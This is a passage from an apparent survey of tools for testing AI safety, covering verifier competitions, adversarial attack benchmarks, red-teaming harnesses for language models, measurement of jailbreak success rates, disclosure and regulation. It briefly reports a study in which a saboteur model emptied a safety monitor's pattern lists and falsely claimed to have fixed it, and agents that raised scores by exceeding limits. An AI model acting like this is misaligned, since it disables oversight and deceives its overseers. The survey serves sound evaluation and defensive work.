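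Human spot checks are the most direct way to find out what a judge misses, but they take a lot of reading when failures are rare. Suppose people read 300 of the 9,608 unflagged transcripts from the first example and find no failures. The 3/*n* rule then gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts are failures. That still allows for up to 96 missed failures, about as many as the judge found. To show that the judge missed no more than five, people would need to read more than half of the transcripts. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests sending people the cases on which the judge is least certain. This finds borderline errors with little reading, but it doesn't find failures that the judge confidently labels harmless.

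Planting flaws reduces the reading needed to check an evaluator, because the researchers already know what it should find. If an evaluator finds all 60 of 60 planted flaws, its miss rate for flaws of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 planted flaws, all found. Current auditors are far from either rate, since the best set of tools in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in only 58% of attempts. The result also applies only to flaws that someone thought to plant, so it provides little evidence about a blind spot that the researchers share with their models.

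A developer can avoid some of these problems by replacing a question for a judge with one that a program can answer. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, the saboteur emptied a safety monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, then claimed to have fixed the monitor. A judge reading the transcript might believe the claim, but a program could run the monitor on 100 messages known to be deceptive and count how many it catches. Neither the saboteur's persuasiveness nor its similarity to the judge would affect the count.

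Such a check works no matter how capable the target is, but it covers only failures someone thought to test for. If the saboteur had instead made the monitor ignore messages sent after midnight, the monitor could still handle all 100 test messages correctly during the day. A proof could rule out such a failure for every message at every hour, provided someone had correctly specified what the monitor must catch.

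## What standardised public tools must contain

Kohli and colleagues wanted engineers to have public tools that reveal a system's failures before deployment, and expected this to require some standardisation. Besides an attack or a verifier, such a tool needs a format for the model and its specification, a program that gives every test the same time and computing power, and a rule for deciding which results count as failures. Engineers also need to know that the tool works, and other people need to be able to interpret the results. The annual verification competition has some version of all of these.

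### A format for networks and specifications

Every tool in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reads the network from one file and the specification from another. The network file uses ONNX, a common format that engineers can also run in a finished product. The specification file uses VNN-LIB, a small language for describing what a counterexample would look like. Take the tiny network from the section on proofs, whose output must not exceed 1.5 for any input from −1 to 1. Its file would contain three conditions:

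*X ≥ −1,  X ≤ 1,  Y > 1.5*

If no input satisfies all three, the specification holds.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so developers' programs for reading it accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper problems. For example, users can't specify in a 1.0 file whether the verifier should treat the network's numbers as exact or rounded. Because rounding can change a network's output, two correctly programmed verifiers could give opposite answers to the same question.

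Version 1.0 also allowed only one run of one network. To prove, for example, that a collision warning never weakens as another aircraft comes closer, an engineer has to compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. Under version 1.0, she had to merge two copies of the network into one larger network. The verifier then checked a network that no aircraft would run, and it couldn't reuse the bounds for one copy on the other.

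Before stating any conditions, a 2.0 file declares each network, the type of number it uses, and the shape of its inputs and outputs. It can also declare that two networks are the same one and refer to values in the hidden layers. Roy and colleagues also defined exactly what every file means and used Agda, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to check that their definitions are consistent. Such a definition is needed to prove that a verifier checks what the file specifies.

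One remaining gap is that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues worked around this by listing the facts that VNN-LIB needs about any network format, such as which number types it supports and which function each network computes. Someone still has to supply those facts for each version of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

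Developers adopted the new version quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a 2.0 file, and most tools could read most of these files. For the rest, they used version 1.0, which the organisers hope to drop next year.

### Equal budgets and the price of a wrong answer

The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Developers can choose a machine with more processors or one with a graphics processor, and ten of the 13 tools used the same graphics machine. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each case, and these limits can total up to six hours. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time and adjust its time limits accordingly. Start-up times range from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, a difference that would otherwise matter a lot in benchmarks that allow only 20 seconds per case.

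Some tools are less affordable than others, even when the machines they run on cost the same. α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, two other tools need MATLAB, and PyRAT's code is closed. An engineer without these licences can't fully repeat the competition.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. Suppose a developer considers letting her tool guess when it is unsure. If a guess is right with probability *p*, guessing pays on average only if

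*10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,  so  p > 0.9375*

But the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool refutes it. If they caught one false proof in ten, a tool would lose 0.1 × 150 − 0.9 × 10 = 6 points on average for each one, and guessing "proved" would raise its expected score whenever *p* was above 0.375. A heavy penalty therefore deters guessing only if enough of the test cases have known answers.

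The total score can also mislead. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, however many properties the benchmark contains, and the others get a proportional share. Each of the 18 VGGNet16 properties is therefore worth about 5.6 points, and each of the 1,080 safeNLP properties about 0.09. For choosing a verifier for a particular kind of network, the results on similar networks are a better guide than the total.

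VNN-COMP entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and the winning team proposed at least five of the competition's benchmarks. This is reasonable for a research competition, since most people who can set hard problems also build verifiers. But a tool that outsiders rely on for safety would need tests set by people with no entry of their own. On the competition's website, the organisers ask proposers to include a program that generates new cases from a random seed, which makes it harder to tune a tool to particular cases.

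### Which counterexamples count

A tool that reports a violation has to submit the input that causes it. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports, run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of the ONNX software, and check the result against the specification.

The tiny network shows why the 2026 rules no longer accept inputs slightly outside the stated range. The specification *y* ≤ 1 is true for inputs from −1 to 1. If inputs could lie up to 0.0001 outside that range, a tool could submit *x* = 1.00005, get an output of 1.00005, and receive credit for refuting a true specification.

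The rules still allow small misses on the output, because a tool may find a real counterexample that narrowly fails when different software reruns it. Such a counterexample earns full points but doesn't overturn another tool's proof, so two tools can give opposite answers to the same borderline case and both earn points. Using a fixed software version lets other people reproduce the verdict, but it doesn't settle which tool is right.

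In 2026 the organisers also published the evaluation platform, mainly because renting machines for so many tools had become expensive. Developers can now run the whole procedure on their own servers before submitting a tool. An engineer outside the competition could use the platform to compare verifiers on her own network, which is close to what Kohli and colleagues had in mind.

### Checking the verifiers

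In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample to contradict it. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this kind of error. They trained networks to misclassify one chosen point near an image and to classify everything else nearby correctly. They kept the wrong label's margin at that point small, because a larger margin would make the point easier for an attack to find. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample. The remaining 206 hidden counterexamples, across 26 networks, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

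Zhou and colleagues mixed these cases with ordinary ones so that developers couldn't assume that every case had a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that every case in the version used in the 2025 competition did have one. A developer who knew this could have hidden a bug without fixing it by making her tool answer "unknown" for every case. Such tests work best while the answers are secret, so a public tool may need to keep some parts private.

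### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is the nearest thing to a standard for attacks on image classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a test meant to give the same result whoever runs it. Results from projected gradient descent depend on the step size the user chooses, and a bad choice can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

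Croce and Hein also changed the loss. Suppose a network gives the right label a score of 10 and the two runners-up 7 and 4. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can defeat an ordinary attack. The usual loss converts scores to probabilities, and the probabilities of the wrong labels become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then disappears. The new loss is a ratio:

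*loss = −(score of right label − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)*

In the example, this is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack runs projected gradient descent with each of these losses. It then runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 networks, it was more than 10% lower. They presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

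*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of networks built around AutoAttack. By 2021 it contained more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download more than 80 of the networks. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, give randomly varying answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because such networks often defeat standard attacks without being robust.

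RobustBench can also detect when its own test may have failed. An attack that uses gradients should normally do better than one that doesn't. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, AutoAttack prints a warning and the ranking marks the entry. The idea for this check came from a network whose designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, with Square Attack responsible for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

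### Where a fixed set of attacks fails

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes groups of networks in which a randomly chosen member answers. On CIFAR-10, these groups kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but almost none under adaptive attacks. RobustBench would have rejected them, but an engineer who downloads AutoAttack on its own may not know that RobustBench excludes such models. A public tool should therefore check whether it suits the model being tested, and AutoAttack's designers have added warnings for this.

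A more elaborate defence combined noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and used an unusual rule to merge the network's votes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding one technique at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
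| Also finding the changes on a copy that simply averages the votes | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of these techniques was new. The largest single drop came from noticing that the voting rule spoiled the gradient and replacing it. A fixed set of attacks can't do this for a rule that the attacks' designers have never seen.

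This suggests that engineers can resolve the tension in the 2019 post between tailored attacks and shared algorithms by standardising the format, the budget and the check on the counterexample, while leaving the search method open. RobustBench partly does this, since it accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to AutoAttack's figure. In the verification competition, the AI-written vibecheck competed under the same rules as tools developed over years. An agent that writes attacks could submit its counterexamples in the same way.

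### Checking the attacks

A shared library doesn't always protect engineers from programming an attack badly, though it should, and this was one of the reasons for CleverHans. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same total number of ordinary runs and gradient calculations. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved.

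On CIFAR-10, the step-adjusting attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Such gaps often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Engineers can't assume that a popular implementation is a good one. In October 2025, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, in *BLACKICE*, counted about 5,600 GitHub users who had bookmarked ART, nearly twice as many as for Microsoft's PyRIT.

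The score used by Cinà and colleagues compares attacks only with one another, so if all of them miss a counterexample, the best still looks nearly perfect. Planted counterexamples solve this problem for attacks, as they do for verifiers. In one such test, an engineer retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have a counterexample nearby, then runs her attack. Zhang's group applied this test to the evaluation that had made the voting defence look strong, and the evaluation's attack found the counterexample in only 60% of cases.

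Attackers also sometimes overstate a defence's weakness by mistake. The first version of that group's attack had a bug that let it change images ten times as much as the rules allowed. The group now recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a program independent of the attack. The verification competition does the same when it reruns submitted counterexamples.

### Tools for language models

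There are many public tools for language models, but they are less standardised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 resources for red teaming, 18 of which could run tests on a model. CSET distinguishes ready-made benchmarks, which are convenient but test for a fixed set of problems, from harnesses, which can run almost any test but require the user to write the test.

| Tool | Maintainer | What the user supplies | What it does |
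|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | A connection to the model | Sends up to thousands of attack prompts per run |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | A target, a goal and usually some code | Lets other AI systems attack the target |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Test cases and code | Runs the user's own tests on many kinds of AI system |

CSET treats garak as a typical ready-made benchmark. Most of its prompts are fixed, and *garak* (2024) notes that a well-protected model may recognise some or all of them. Passing these prompts is therefore weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that passing the fixed attacks tested by Nasr and colleagues was. But garak can also generate new attack strings with published methods such as GCG.

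PyRIT is closer to Petri. A user combines a target, a procedure for running the attack, converters that rewrite prompts and a scorer that rates the answers. This gives the user more freedom than garak but takes more skill. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), who built a competing tool, summarise earlier studies in which PyRIT required a lot of prompt writing, lacked formal reporting and rarely succeeded with a single message. The summary also criticises garak for relying on static prompts and having a high margin of error.

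Inspect provides software for running tests, but users choose the content, so two laboratories can both use it and run tests with nothing in common. Shared benchmarks standardise the content. HarmBench supplies a list of harmful requests and a classifier to judge the answers, so researchers can at least try different attacks on the same task. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps some of the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark private so that developers can't train on them.

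Most of these tools are weakest in how they define a failure. More than half of the tools in the CSET survey used an AI judge, and none had built-in support for human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the judges were. Lempinen and colleagues cite two studies that recommend combining human and AI judges. One of these studies also found that most tools treat each test run in isolation, although a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

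A tool can also work perfectly but test for the wrong thing. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that can read and send email. A tool that plants hidden instructions in emails can show whether an outsider could steal company data, but not whether the assistant might destroy the company's files while carrying out an ordinary request.

The tools also need maintenance, and CSET notes that many have no active developer to add new attacks. Kaplan and colleagues at the software company Databricks packaged 14 open-source tools, including garak and PyRIT, in a single download with every version fixed. They had to isolate CleverHans and ART from the rest because these two depend on older libraries that conflict with those the newer tools use. Fixing the versions lets other people repeat a test exactly, but someone still has to update the package as attacks improve.

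### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Most of these tools can report an attack success rate, and readers naturally compare the rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from January 2026 by six researchers at Microsoft, argues that such comparisons are often meaningless because studies count success differently. Some make one attempt per request. Others make many and count the request as broken if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

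*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. The same model can therefore look nearly safe in one study and badly broken in another that uses the same attack but allows more attempts.

The Microsoft researchers found this problem in a well-known comparison. A method that varies the settings controlling how a model chooses its words had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the gradient method GCG. But the 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% from a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

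The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the average rate for single attempts alone. Suppose two models each comply on 20% of single attempts. The first always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, so its rate is still 20% after 49 attempts. The second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so its rate after 49 attempts is almost 100%. Researchers saw a similar effect in Llama 2. Making its word choice more random hardly changed the success rate for single attempts, except at the most extreme settings, but greatly raised the rate over 49.

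They also sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges. A new jailbreak should clearly beat simple repetition before anyone attributes its success to its design.

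Some of the requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, the researchers judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two did not. A model that answers harmless requests like these still gets a worse safety score.

The paper recommends defining what a test measures, comparing only quantities of the same kind, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. A useful report might read: "Of 200 requests, 30 succeeded on the first attempt and 110 within 100 attempts; people confirmed every success." The report should also give the model's version and settings, the computing used, the full list of requests, and the limit on answer length, because Mantas Mazeika and others found that measured success rates fall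 as the target writes longer answers.

A complete log would let other researchers recalculate the rate in their own way. CSET warns that long logs can overwhelm readers, while a single percentage hides the differences between prompts and leaves no way to check the result. A public tool should therefore produce both the complete log and the percentage.

### What standards bodies have defined

Formal standards so far cover vocabulary and method more than software. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a common terminology for attacks on machine learning and defences against them. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. An engineer who follows either document still has to choose an attack or a verifier and decide how long to run it.

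MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue that gives each attack technique a number. Prompt injection, for example, is AML.T0051 and jailbreaking is AML.T0054. Kaplan and colleagues used these numbers to show which kinds of attack their 14 tools cover. Shared numbers make it easier to spot a missing kind of test, but they don't measure how thorough a test was. A tool with ten outdated jailbreak prompts can have the same number as one that runs an adaptive search.

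VNN-LIB went further than any of these because its users needed their programs to exchange files and could try them in a yearly competition. Its developers also had an easier task, since they only had to express conditions on numbers, not what makes an answer harmless.

### Which tools meet the requirements

| Requirement | Verifiers (VNN-COMP 2026) | Attacks on images (AutoAttack and RobustBench) | Language models (garak, PyRIT, Inspect) |
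|---|---|---|---|
| Shared format for models and specifications | Yes, though ONNX lacks a formal definition | Yes, for small changes to images | They connect to many models but share no format for specifications |
| Reference attacks or verifiers | Yes, though some need paid licences | Yes, four attacks | In garak and PyRIT; Inspect users supply their own tests |
| Fixed budget | Yes, equal-cost machines and time limits | Yes, set numbers of steps and queries | Left to the user |
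| Clear rule for failure | Yes, organisers rerun each counterexample | Yes, the label changes within the allowed limit | Often an AI judge with unknown error rates |
| Checks on the tool itself | Partly, through planted counterexamples and known answers | Partly, through automatic warnings and outside attacks | Little evidence that the judges are reliable |
| Comparable reports | Yes, with public result files and scoring programs | Yes, with the best known attack listed | Rarely, since users count attempts and successes differently |

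## Arguments for and against making the tools public

Kohli and colleagues wanted public tools so that engineers could find failures before those failures did widespread harm. The need is more pressing because most organisations that use AI don't build it. A hospital that buys a chatbot is responsible for the patients it might harm, but probably employs nobody who could write an adaptive attack. Without public tools, the hospital has to rely on what the seller says.

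Publication also lets outsiders check developers' claims. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) said that no leading company provided reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked. It quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the need for outside testers: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

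Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have its contents. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicised red-teaming exercises, most of them run by the company that had built the model. Examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of them, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, for only one. Other researchers could run those attacks on their own models, but they could not repeat the other five exercises in full.

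Errors in public tools are also easier to find. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three verifiers, and a comparison of public libraries showed that one version of a standard attack worked far worse than another.

However, not everyone can use a public tool. CSET found that teams without programmers can use only tools with ready-made interfaces, and those tools may not cover the risks the teams care about. The hospital might still have to pay someone to adapt a free tool to its chatbot.

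### Permission to run the tests

An outsider also needs permission to use the tools on someone else's model. In 2024, most leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, whatever the purpose. Longpre's group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during research in the public interest. One of these researchers was an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund, which quickly cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

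Researchers could also face lawsuits. One US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and another lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Some researchers responded by choosing harmless topics or sharing their findings only with close contacts, so the public might not learn about some flaws.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts. To avoid choosing the researchers itself, the company could let universities or non-profits approve them, or it could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

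People who misuse the tools could claim to be researchers, but the legal protection would depend on what they had done. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would lose it for breaking the rules. The harder question is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which left researchers with little certainty. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. This matters for tests of image generators, because possessing some of the images they can produce is a crime.

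Companies have taken some steps towards these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposals. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Adoption is voluntary, and companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support those whom others sue over authorised work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. CyberScoop contrasts the framework with OpenAI's network of outside testers, in which OpenAI chooses the members and commissions the work, sometimes for only five to ten hours a year.

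### Reporting what the tools find

If a researcher uses a public tool to find a prompt that breaks models from three companies, she has to report it three times, because companies rarely pass such reports to competitors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while MITRE's had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know which systems existed, and some posted their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

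Longpre and Zhu's group built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. It turns the answers into a machine-readable file that the researcher can send to any number of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The system keeps no copy by default, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The designers improved the form after watching security researchers use it to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster handling of them.

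If public tools let thousands of engineers run the same attack, many will find the same flaw. Developers will then have a greater need for a quick way to recognise duplicate reports and warn one another.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Anyone, including criminals, can download a publicly released attack. Panfilov's group released the attack programs from Claudini, so a thief trying to hijack an email assistant can use the same code as the developer testing it.

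The risk of releasing a tool depends on what it does. A program that proves properties of a collision-avoidance network gives a criminal little help, but one that writes jailbreaks may give a lot. Keeping a model's weights secret blocks direct gradient attacks but gives only partial protection. *FLARE-AI* notes that some flaws affect many models at once. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

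Supporters of publication point to computer security, where companies once threatened researchers who looked for flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". This is a good precedent for letting outsiders test AI systems, since the department can still prosecute researchers who act in bad faith. It is a weaker precedent for publishing attack programs, because nobody can take back a program once a criminal has downloaded it.

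How quickly developers repair the flaws also matters. For ordinary software, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior* that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Disclosure therefore speeds up repairs, though the finding doesn't show that they arrive before attackers exploit the flaw.

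Language models are harder to repair than ordinary software because their behaviour doesn't come from lines of code that anyone can correct. A developer can block a reported prompt within hours, but a reworded version may still work. MetaSecAlign, for example, resisted known attacks but not adaptive ones. Users of open-weight models may also keep running the old version after the developer releases a better one.

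Keeping attack programs secret also protects less than it did in 2019. A coding agent can now run 100 experiments towards a new attack for a few hundred dollars, so a capable criminal may soon be able to produce what a researcher withholds. The case for secrecy is stronger for a finished attack on a particular product, where researchers can follow the usual computer security practice of telling the company first and publishing later. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic accepts researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing. For a general search method, there may be no single company to warn, and delaying publication is less useful.

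### Training to the test

Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it, either deliberately or accidentally when its prompts end up in their training data. Scores on the test then overstate how much the models have improved.

A tester can measure the effect by keeping some of the test private. Suppose a model fails on 2% of 200 public prompts and on 10% of 200 private prompts written in the same way. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

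*√(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.023*

The gap of 8 percentage points is more than three times this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The public score makes the model look safer than it is.

Test prompts are hard to keep private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt the tester sends. The tester can run the model on her own machines, replace the prompts after each use, or ask the developer to promise not to keep them.

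Test cases are easier to replace when a program such as Bloom can write new ones. But a developer with the same program could generate a million cases and train a model on them. If the cases are varied enough, the model learns the behaviour the test was meant to encourage. But if every scenario involves an office email account, it may learn to behave well only in offices. Testers can check for this with a second generator that works differently and is kept private.

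New cases may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Testers can measure the difference by running an older model on both sets. If it fails 8% of last year's cases and 12% of this year's, the test has become harder, and a new model that fails 10% this year may well be an improvement.

### When people take a pass for proof

A public tool can also give false confidence. If a company reports that its model passed a well-known program's tests, customers may assume that the model is safe. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

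Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what the testers should report. Some exercises gave paid volunteers or visitors to an event a short time to make a model misbehave. Many participants kept repeating whatever worked, so risks that took longer to explore may have gone untested. The researchers could study only what companies had disclosed, and they accept that companies may do useful testing in private. They object to treating the words "red teaming" as evidence without knowing what the testers did.

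One proposal is a list of questions that a report on a test should answer. Before the test, the testers should state which version of the model they are examining, what safeguards it has, which risks they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. During the test, they should record who took part, what access they had, and how much time and computing they used. Afterwards, they should say who can read the findings, justify anything they withhold, and name the person responsible for fixing the problems found.

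Such rules would make an empty pass easier to recognise. "The model passed" would become "The model failed on none of 300 new prompts of this kind, so its failure rate on such prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence". Customers could then see that the test didn't measure the failure rate on other kinds of prompt. The rules won't help readers who look only at the headline, but customers and regulators could refuse to accept a report without these details.

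Keeping the tools private wouldn't stop a company from reporting a pass on a weak test. It can report a pass on a secret test just as easily, and nobody outside the company can find out how weak the test was.

### Who pays for the tools

Companies that build or sell AI pay for much of the work on public tools. NVIDIA maintains garak, Microsoft maintains PyRIT, and Anthropic developed Petri before handing it over. The UK government pays for Inspect through its AI Security Institute. Academics created AutoAttack and RobustBench, and academics also run the verification competition.

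A company that funds a tool could leave out the tests its own models fail. Open code limits this, because outsiders can see what is missing and add it. It gives less protection against a company that chooses which tests to run on its model, or who runs them. Longpre and colleagues note that auditors have a well-known conflict of interest when the company they audit selects them. Public funding would avoid that conflict, but the tool would then depend on government budgets and priorities. A fee on all large developers, paid to a body that none of them controls, could provide steadier funding.

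AI agents may reduce the work of maintaining the tools by rewriting old code and adding new attacks. People would still have to check that each new attack stays within the rules of the test, since agents in Claudini raised their scores by exceeding the limits.

### Degrees of release

Developers can also publish some parts of a tool and restrict others.

| Degree of release | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
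|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and data | RobustBench | Anyone can repeat and improve the test | Developers can train on it, and attackers can use it |
| Open method, some private tests | AILuminate | Private results can expose training to the test | Outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the private part |
| Access for vetted testers | Project Glasswing | Defenders can get a head start | Whoever vets the testers can exclude critics and small organisations |
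| In-house only | Replaying recent user conversations | The developer can use confidential data | Outsiders can't check the result |

Project Glasswing is a precedent from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Fortune (2026) described these organisations as trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and reported on 2 June that Anthropic had added another 150.

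On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The original partners therefore had a head start of about two months, the 150 newcomers had about a week, and organisations outside the group had none. A head start is most useful to organisations that can repair flaws quickly, and it ends when another developer releases an equally capable model without such safeguards.

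The US government has adopted a similar sequence for new models. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an order signed in June gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

Some parts of a testing tool can be released more fully than others. Releasing file formats, verifiers and the software that runs and logs tests carries little risk, and outsiders need them to check results. Test prompts are more useful if some stay private. Working attacks on products in use should go first to the companies that can fix them. Keeping an entire tool in-house is hardest to justify, except where the test uses people's private conversations.

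### What laws and voluntary agreements require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring standard tools. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't name any tool. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists methods such as red teaming and simulation. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but leaves the choice of software open.

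Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

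The signatories each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor still has to decide how to test whether the controls meet these aims.

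The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers could still read the report as a general endorsement. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they didn't examine. Her firm sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. An auditor could run garak's fixed prompts for an afternoon or search for adaptive attacks for a month, and report either as an independent assessment.

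In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that audits of AI systems must be mandatory and independent. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The choice of tools would therefore be largely up to the regulator.

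| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Documented adversarial testing | Must be standardised, but none named |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Lists methods, not software |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor and minimum internal standards | Left to companies and auditors |
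| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The least prescriptive of the three proposals | Left to a regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Left to a regulator |
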